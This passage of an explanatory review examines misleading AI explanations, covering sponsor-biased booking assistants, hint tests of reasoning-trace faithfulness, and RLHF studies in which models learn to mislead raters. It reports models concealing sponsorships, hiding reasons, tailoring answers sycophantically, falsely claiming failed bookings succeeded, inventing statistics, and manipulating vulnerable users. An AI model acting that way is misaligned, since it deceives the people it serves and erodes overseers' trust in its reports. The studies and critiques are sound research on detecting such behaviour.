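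All three groups that read about the environment also saw a badge on the greener options. The badge can't explain the differences between those groups, but the wording's effect may depend on it, because text alone had a much weaker effect in a pilot. The choices were hypothetical, and the options were closely matched. A sentence about landfill might easily sway someone choosing between two similar coffees but have little effect if the greener hotel room costs €40 more.

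People's opinions of the explanations poorly predicted what they chose. Those who read the plain fact found the explanations more useful than those who read nothing about the environment, but the two groups chose much the same options. Satisfaction with the choice was about equal in all four groups. A company that relied on questionnaires would therefore have missed the effect on choices.

### Is a well-meant nudge manipulation?

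These explanations are nudges, because they change how options appear in ways that predictably steer people, without removing any option or changing its price. Halimeh and colleagues argue that the explanations preserve users' autonomy, because everyone could still choose any of the four options. The environment is also a good reason to prefer a hotel, and spelling out the benefit may help people see why a certificate such as Green Key matters, since someone who has never heard of it learns little from the name.

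The benefit wording doesn't seem to have worked by informing people, which would have been ordinary persuasion. It worked about as well for coffee, where "recycled packaging" needs no explanation. People who read the plain fact also noticed the environmental content about as much as the other two groups did, but it didn't change their choices.

The main argument for calling the nudge manipulation is that its wording was used because psychological research predicts it will change choices. On Klenk's indifference view, the reason for using the wording is what matters. The researchers themselves also suggest that the wording gave people a shortcut for settling a close decision and didn't change what they believed.

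The social norm has a more basic problem, which is that Claude was prompted to give "a concrete behavioral observation about what similar guests actually did" but received only the user's preferences and the hotel's attributes, with no booking records. An audit found that 99.2% of the environmental statements agreed with the verified certificate or packaging claim, but that comparison can't establish what other guests did. If Claude invented the guests, the explanation is deceptive, and even a committed environmentalist could reasonably object to it.

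The phrase "recommended for its certification" is also only partly faithful to how the software chose hotels. The software reserved two of the four places for greener options, but it ranked hotels for each person only by the facilities that person had asked for.

Even if these prompts are meant to encourage greener choices, a hotel chain could use them to fill its most profitable rooms. Halimeh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that operators should be open about their persuasive intent. They cite evidence that nudges often still work when people know about them. Openness is a reasonable test, because customers who are told that a site words its explanations to encourage greener choices can discount the wording. The benefit wording could pass that test if its claims are accurate, but telling people about the nudge wouldn't excuse made-up guests.

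### Good reasons for a longer route

In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used explanations to promote options that people had a reason to avoid. They imagined a shopkeeper who pays a navigation service to send drivers past the shop. Fifty people chose between several routes on maps that showed each route's travel time. An AI agent then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and they chose again.

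| Agent | What came with the recommendation | How often people changed their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | A long discussion of topography, traffic signals and similar matters | Over 43% |
| Contrastive | A comparison with worse routes only | Over 43% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the driver's taste | 18% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% |
| Plain table | Routes ranked by speed, with no explanation | 10.7% |

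The exhaustive agent is the clearest case of steering people with true statements. Masters and colleagues describe it as entirely truthful, but its remarks were general and added no information about the routes on the map. The explanation misled people by encouraging the reasonable assumption that the software had data about traffic signals and that this data outweighed the longer travel time.

The contrastive agent is like a loan site that recommends Loan B because it is cheaper than Loans C and D, without mentioning Loan A. Even if each comparison were accurate, the borrower would get the wrong impression of where Loan B ranks.

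The paper emphasises that 88% of participants changed their minds at least once, but the rates in the table are more informative because a single switch in the whole session was enough to count towards that figure. Switching also had no downside, because nobody had to drive the extra minutes. Part of the difference between the exhaustive agent and the plain table may come from the table itself, which made the travel times easier to compare. Testing a recommendation with no explanation or table would have shown how much the explanations added.

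At the end, participants chose an agent to install in their own car, and 78% chose either the exhaustive or the contrastive agent, the two that had misled them most often.

People may not see a long explanation as a warning sign. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to compare manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. Participants readily noticed an apparent commercial agenda or an overconfident tone, but often treated politeness, flattery and wordiness as normal for a chatbot. A tactic that people overlook doesn't necessarily persuade them, though. Flattery persuaded few people in the route experiment.

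### Models with a sponsor in their instructions

AI assistants now carry advertising. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, Google had extended adverts in its AI Overviews to eleven more countries by December 2025, and OpenAI's pilot in ChatGPT reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Shi and colleagues also mention a pilot of "sponsored follow-up questions" in AI search, which could influence what a user asks next.

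An advert in a separate, labelled space can leave the answer and its explanation unchanged. The risk is greater when an operator includes the sponsor in the model's instructions for writing its answer. Wu and colleagues tested how models respond to such instructions. They wrote the instructions themselves, so their results don't show that Google or OpenAI uses them.

One study gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant whose owner earned a commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but let it decide. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much as the other.

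Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well-off, based on clues such as their occupation. On average, they recommended it to 64% of these customers and 49% of poorer ones. Even a rich customer gains nothing by spending several hundred dollars more, though she may care less about the money. In another test, the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, and the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

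To separate the customer's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the commission and fitted this formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (cₙ − cₛ) / w + γ × r × cₛ)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. α represents the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β its response to the customer's extra cost and γ its response to the commission. Most models had a moderate or strong tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, and they responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission. They don't seem to have calculated how much the company would earn, and the instruction to favour a sponsor apparently affected them more than the amount the sponsor paid.

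### Favourable descriptions and missing disclosures

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it described that flight more favourably and whether it didn't disclose the sponsorship. The ranges below cover poorer and well-off customers, for models that reasoned before answering.

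| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93–94% | 18–43% | 81–84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 31–55% | 55–77% | 61–76% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56–69% | 0% | 100% |

The last two columns count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. The paper's text gives lower figures for Claude, 28% and 50%, than the first column does.

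Wu and colleagues judged the replies by the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of cooperative conversation, under which speakers should say only what they have grounds to believe, give as much information as the listener needs, stay relevant and be clear. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so the models kept to the first norm, but the models still steered customers by what they emphasized and left out.

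The researchers chose the sponsors at random, so an impartial assistant should have described the sponsored flight as better at most half the time, even if it ignored the price. Grok described it as better almost every time. Most of the newer models stated the price, although Qwen left it out of about a quarter of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

Claude never described the sponsored flight more favourably when it reasoned first, but it never disclosed the sponsorship either. Its replies resembled the unfaithful loan explanation, which gives only true reasons but omits the commercial one, so a customer checking for exaggeration would have found nothing wrong.

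Wu and colleagues also tested whether ten models would promote sponsored services. When a student asked for help with a maths problem, all ten tried to solve it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a sponsored study service 47% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 39% and Claude 25%. GPT-5.1 never did. In the other test, someone in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The models had instructions to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude promoted them at most 1% of the time, while each of the other nine models did so at least 60% of the time.

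GPT-5.1 resisted promoting study services but not payday loans, so good behaviour with one kind of sponsor doesn't show that a model is safe with another. Telling models to put the customer first was also unreliable. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. The paper doesn't establish why.

Ordinary tests of a model's ability are unlikely to show that it has been told to promote a sponsor. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that instructing models to include adverts lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

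### Repeating the experiments

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the four main experiments on twelve models. Ten were models whose weights anyone can download, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were the only ones that Wu and colleagues had also tested. The replication supports the general pattern but can't confirm the figures for Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Llama or GPT-5.1, which it didn't cover.

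The ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. When a customer had already chosen another airline, the models brought up the sponsored flight 42% of the time. Of those replies, 52% described it more favourably and 72% did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

The replication also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo responded strongly to the customer's wealth and hardly at all to the commission. When wealth rose from $500 to $200,000, the share of sponsored recommendations rose from 10–15% to about 90%. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share by at most 7 percentage points.

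The paper also notes that its α for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, is close to the 0.86 that Wu and colleagues reported. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two formulas used different variables and apparently different scales. Wu and colleagues list an α of 0 for Claude 4.5 Opus, which never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers when it reasoned first. This makes sense if they reported α as a probability, but in the replication's formula an α of 0 would mean recommending the sponsored flight half the time.

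The exact rates depend heavily on how researchers classify the replies. Both papers used GPT-4o as a judge for most measures. On the same set of replies, GPT-4o counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, while the smaller GPT-4o mini counted 71%. Judgements about disclosure varied even more. In an early version of the replication, the judge could also read the model's reasoning trace. It wrongly counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the customer, which cut the measured rate of concealment to 3%.

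The payday-loan results look the most alarming. The downloadable models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 conversations, and the OpenAI models in all 200. But the researchers counted these replies by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as a promotion. They estimate from a check of 30 replies that such mistakes inflate the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, since even finding no mistakes among them would be compatible with an error rate of about 10%. The true rates are probably still high, but the exact figures are uncertain.

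### Asking for a table

The replication also tested what customers can do for themselves by adding one of four short requests to the customer's message and measuring how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
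| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the last request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule alone cut the rate for the downloadable models to 2.4%, so the table could have reduced it only slightly further. The table may have helped more with GPT-4o, which recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time with the rule alone and never when the request also included a table. The researchers didn't test a table without the rule.

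The request also depends on the customer knowing what to ask for. "Cheapest" is clear enough for two flights with similar schedules, but a borrower who asks for the cheapest loan might get the one with the lowest monthly payment unless she knows to ask about the total cost. The flight experiment also gave the model a complete list of options. A real operator could leave a rival's offer out of the data, and then no table would include it.

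Nobody tried these requests in the payday-loan conversations. The researchers doubt the requests would help there, because someone in financial distress cannot shop around. They see safety training as the only remaining protection.

### How people respond to advisers with a hidden aim

The experiments above measured what models recommended, not whether customers followed the advice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed decisions with assistants built on GPT-4o. Some considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping scenarios, one harmful product had a low initial price but required a subscription that eventually put the buyer over budget.

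One assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. All three had information about the participants' personalities. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

For purchases, an assistant with a hidden goal multiplied the odds that someone would rate the promoted option above the good one by 5.24 compared with neutral advice, and the assistant with psychological tactics multiplied them by 7.96. For emotional problems, the figures were 5.52 and 5.71. An increase in odds can sound larger than it is. If 10% of people had preferred the harmful option after neutral advice, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that share to about 37%.

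The researchers found no clear evidence that the list of tactics made an assistant more effective overall, so an operator might only need to give the model a goal. They call the findings preliminary because the decisions were hypothetical and the stakes were low. The experiment tested whole conversations in which the assistant had access to personality information, so it can't show how much effect a single slanted explanation would have.

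A smaller experiment suggests that AI-written text can affect purchases even when nobody is trying to sell anything. Seventy people read either product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the reviews and 84% after reading the summaries, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The researchers also found that summaries could change the tone of a text or invent details, so emphasis alone may not explain the difference.

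The best evidence on financial choices comes from *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that the better fund wasn't immediately obvious and that participants earned more if they chose well. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a chatbot or a human adviser.

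The chatbot increased the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and reduced it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less. The comparison group received no advice, so these figures combine the effect of the recommendation with that of the reasons for it.

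The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. This may have given them a reason to be suspicious, but to find out which fund was cheaper, they still had to compare the costs themselves or trust the chatbot.

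## Misleading explanations that nobody asked the model to give

The loan site's assistant can give the borrower a misleading explanation even if the site earns no commission and doesn't instruct the assistant on which loan to favour. Something in her message may influence the recommendation without appearing among the reasons, or the model may have learned in training to write explanations that people approve of, accurate or not.

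Both problems often involve sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user's existing view. If the borrower mentions that Loan B looks cheaper to her, the assistant may recommend Loan B because she said so, but justify it by the monthly payment. She would mistake this for an independent second opinion, even though the assistant is repeating her own view.

### The hint test

Researchers look for unstated reasons with a simple experiment. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. The score covers only the answers that changed:

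acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test for such explanations on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, the correct option in the prompt's worked examples was always in the same position. The models often picked the option in that position for a new question, and when it was wrong, they wrote detailed justifications for it. Barez and colleagues report that biases like this cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

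Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models that did, using six kinds of hint, and the results were not much better. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in the same work, traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader who takes length as a sign of care would be more likely to trust the traces that left it out. It also reports that when further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

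In an example from Barez and colleagues, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a statement that the answer was 4. The model wrote a step-by-step derivation that ended in 4 and would look like an ordinary calculation to a reader. An analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

### Results for newer models

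Young ran the hint test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts, and on average they acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often.

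Young scored the traces in two ways. The stricter method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. The looser method accepted any trace with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
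| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the second row is the most informative. The traces almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half the cases the strict judge did not find that they relied on the professor's view. Those traces apparently mentioned the view and then gave other reasons for the same answer. A reader would know about the professor but would probably think the model had reached the answer independently.

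The figures also depend on the wording of the hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference partly to blunter hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and partly to possible model updates. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that newer models' explanations are more honest.

Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. This is the more worrying result for end users, because many of them read only the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces but never in its final answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in 99.3% of traces and 79.9% of answers, so the omission isn't inevitable.

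Medical questions show a similar pattern. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared several misleading cues in three models. A cue that simply gave an answer was the one all three followed most often and most often failed to disclose.

Reasoning traces are also becoming less complete, because the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

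### Answers fitted to the user

Deferring to a professor can be reasonable because the professor is an expert, and it isn't the same as agreeing with the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, tested something closer to sycophancy by giving models information about the person asking. They tested 15 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model had material suggesting that the user was liberal or conservative.

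This material reached the model in different ways. It could be part of the user's message, or software could fetch it from elsewhere, as when an assistant searches someone's email. It could also state the preference outright or leave the model to infer it from raw messages, notes or browsing history. The researchers then measured how often an answer matched the user's preference without the trace recording a decision to tailor it:

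unstated tailoring = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose trace includes the decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of their traces include that decision, unstated tailoring makes up 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30%, of all answers.

Answers followed the preference between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on how the models received the material. All 15 models were less likely to record the decision when software had fetched the material than when the user had supplied it. They were also less likely to record it when they had to infer the preference than when it was explicit in the material. The rate of unstated tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for fetched material.

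The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact rates, because a second judging model found more acknowledgements for every model tested. Some matches must also be due to chance, since each question had only two sides. The researchers limited this problem by counting only cases in which the model had not taken a side when it knew nothing about the user.

If the borrower types that she worries about monthly bills, she will at least recognise that worry in the answer. If the assistant learns of it from her old emails, she has less reason to suspect that the advice was tailored to her, and the trace is less likely to mention the tailoring. Telling the models to name their sources and say how each one shaped the answer did not reliably help. This instruction narrowed the gap in unstated tailoring between fetched and user-supplied material for seven models but widened it for four. In the Qwen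 models, it narrowed the gap mainly by increasing unstated tailoring to what users had said themselves.

### Incomplete, unfaithful or still useful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread across many parts working at once, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. The trace might omit the hint but still report other steps that mattered.

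The researchers tested this on three small models. At least 80% of the explanations counted as unfaithful under the usual hint test. But many of them passed other faithfulness tests, and an explanation could carry part of a hint's effect on the answer without mentioning it. They also generated many explanations for the same question. With 16 tries and a hint about a professor, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint reached nearly 90% for Google's Gemma 3 but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models.

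That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the borrower reads only one explanation. Even if each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a batch of 16 would contain at least one mention about 90% of the time. For the two hints that didn't involve a person's opinion, extra tries made little difference even across the whole batch. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain every omission, since the traces the medical study examined for undisclosed cues had a median length of 77 sentences.

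Still, Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. Barez and colleagues, whose position they criticise, now sort flawed explanations by how useful they still are. They treat an explanation built around a concealed hint as actively misleading. An explanation that leaves out a mental shortcut, like the lookup table in the addition example, is incomplete but can be useful if someone validates it. Explanations with errors that the model silently corrects fall in between. For example, a model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next line. The final answer is right, but anyone who followed the written steps would get it wrong.

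An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument. A valid proof is valid even if the model guessed the proof strategy from memory. $212 a month is within the borrower's $250 limit whether or not that fact produced the recommendation. In one study that Young cites, which used 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints, compared with 94.6% of harmful ones. Leaving out a helpful hint may not harm a reader who only wants the solution and can check it.

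This defence works when the reader can check the stated reasons and those reasons settle the matter. It is weaker for advice, where many considerations count and the assistant has to choose which to mention. If the assistant starts from the borrower's stated preference and then looks for support, it may give reasons for Loan B that are all true but leave out the extra $1,470. An unfaithful explanation also gives her a poor basis for predicting what the assistant will say next. She may expect it to switch to Loan A if her limit rises to $400, when it would keep agreeing with whatever she seemed to want.

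### When training rewards seeming right

Hint tests examine a finished model. Other research studies whether training itself can make explanations more misleading, starting with the influence of the people who judge a model's answers.

Suppose a rater has three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long story is correct. She can't read the whole story, so she approves answers that look well supported. A developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict such approvals, and adjusts the first model until its answers score highly. The first model can raise its score by making its mistakes harder to spot, which is sometimes easier to learn than answering correctly.

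Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three measures in this process. R* is whether an answer is correct, R^human is whether a person with limited time approves it, and R^train is the automatic score used in training. The worry is that training on R^train will increase R^human without increasing R*.

The study used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program the model had written was correct, and they could run tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before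 or after training.

The researchers used two rewards for the reading task, one that imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
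|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The raters used the full three minutes on reading answers both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't getting lazier.

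Training changed the model's explanations in ways that made errors harder to catch. Its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, whereas before training they might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the trained version was better at it. In a question about free access to research journals, it presented made-up economic statistics as quotations, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs also became harder to read, so raters tended to run simple tests, which the programs often passed.

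### A dispute over the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that it cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model's input didn't include the stories, so the reward model couldn't identify correct answers. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and almost all it could learn was to write persuasively.

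In a rerun of the reading task with the general reward, a newer Llama model, and the full story shown to both models, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The original setup had shown no improvement. With the newer model but the stories shortened again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the limits on information as realistic, since people judge answers without reading everything. That fairly describes some raters, but a developer would normally try to give the model enough information to answer, and the original paper did not mention the missing text. Its experiment is better evidence of what happens when a reward can't track the truth than of what happens in ordinary training.

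The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human raters. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and nobody has measured whether those remaining errors became more convincing. Cut-off text may explain less of the result in the programming task, because it affected only about a third of the problems.

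### Learning which users to mislead

Some companies also train models on ratings from users themselves, such as a thumbs-up. A model usually has little information about paid raters, but a user's messages reveal a good deal about her. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from such ratings by repeatedly training a small Llama model on feedback from users simulated by other language models.

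In one setting, the model tried and failed to book a trip, and simulated users disliked hearing about errors. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or gave reasons against the trip, such as bad weather in New York. In another setting, users were considering something harmful, and the model learned to leave the drawbacks out of its advice. It also learned to be sycophantic, agreeing strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

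In one experiment, users discussed personal problems with a model, and only 2% of them were "gameable", meaning that they would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage such behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the trained model and the original, because they rarely include the cues that prompt the model to do this.

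These users were artificial, and the descriptions of gameable ones implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Real people give less obvious signals. However, the effect persisted when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce this targeting, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens.

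In deployed systems, the evidence is clearer for sycophancy than for the targeting of vulnerable users. Young cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users had suggested. Williams and colleagues say it remains unclear how much of this comes from training on human feedback and how much from the text models are first trained on. Chandna and colleagues, despite their doubts about Wen's experiment, say that production systems optimised on user feedback have developed incentives to mislead. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The episode doesn't show that the model treated vulnerable users differently from others.

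### Misleading output and intent to mislead

All these experiments measure what models write, not whether they intend to mislead anyone, and the results can be explained without such intent. Training keeps whatever changes raise the reward. If raters are more likely to approve an argument that no longer contradicts itself, such arguments become more common, even if nothing in the model represents the goal of fooling a rater.

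Descriptions of the results sometimes go further. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence internally and "systematically suppress" it in their answers. The evidence is that certain words appear in the trace but not in the answer. But the questions required the model to select exactly one option, and a short reply would leave out most of the trace, including things nobody would want to conceal.

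Williams and colleagues found evidence that looks more like intent. They asked their trained model to reason privately before replying, and compared its reasoning about the same user with and without the gullible traits. When the user had those traits, the reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate them, nearly always for their supposed good. In rare cases it gave a harmful motive without claiming to help the user. None of this appeared in the messages to users.

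A trace is itself an explanation, so if traces are often wrong about why a model chose an answer, they may also be wrong about why it misled someone. For this reason, Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent. They call the pattern motivated reasoning, because the traces reliably contained a justification for whatever training had rewarded, sometimes based on a misreading of the user's situation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) goes further, arguing that a trace is only a verbal product of the model's computation, generated after it, alongside it or only partly through it, and not the model's own reasoning. That seems too strong as a general rule, given Zaman and Srivastava's evidence that traces can influence answers, but it is a good reason not to treat a trace as an admission of intent.

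Changes in behaviour are no easier to interpret. When Williams and colleagues removed from the training data conversations that another model had judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and more often talked users out of the trip. The filter may simply have removed one behaviour that users rewarded and left the next most rewarding one in place. That explanation is simpler than a calculated change of tactics, which is what we would suspect in a person who did the same after a warning.

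## Safeguards at the moment of decision

Before she signs, the borrower needs to notice that the argument for Loan B is misleading, whether the cause was a commission or a training process. Researchers have tried giving people arguments on both sides, holding back the advice until they have thought for themselves, adding a way to check the advice, and labelling manipulative wording. A good safeguard makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject right ones. It also matters who has to install the safeguard, because a site that earns money from Loan B has little reason to add anything that puts customers off the loan.

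### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation gives reasons why an answer may be right and reasons why it may be wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested such explanations on high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. The participants, in five groups of 25, saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek's R1 model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and lost 25 cents of their bonus for every mistake.

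| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted both equally often would score zero.

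People who read two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only these explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning traces made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. Their figures don't support the claim about traces. People who read the full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted many more right ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read two-sided explanations did. Palod and colleagues also state that only two-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones, but the summaries did this too, by smaller amounts.

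The sample is small for differences of this size. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point gap between two-sided explanations and the answer alone is about seven judgements. In the main statistical model, people accepted significantly fewer wrong answers when shown both sides than when shown one (p = .017), but not significantly fewer than when shown the answer alone (p = .156). A simpler comparison in the same paper can't rule out that one-sided and two-sided explanations did equally well. There is therefore some evidence that giving both sides is safer than giving one, but not much that it is safer than giving no explanation.

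People also rated one-sided explanations as helpful more often (83% of the time) than two-sided explanations (72%) or full traces (57%). An operator who chose explanations by user ratings would pick the kind that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found the same trade-off with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It asked 80 crowd workers, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 factual claims each that other people had written to be hard to check.

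| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |

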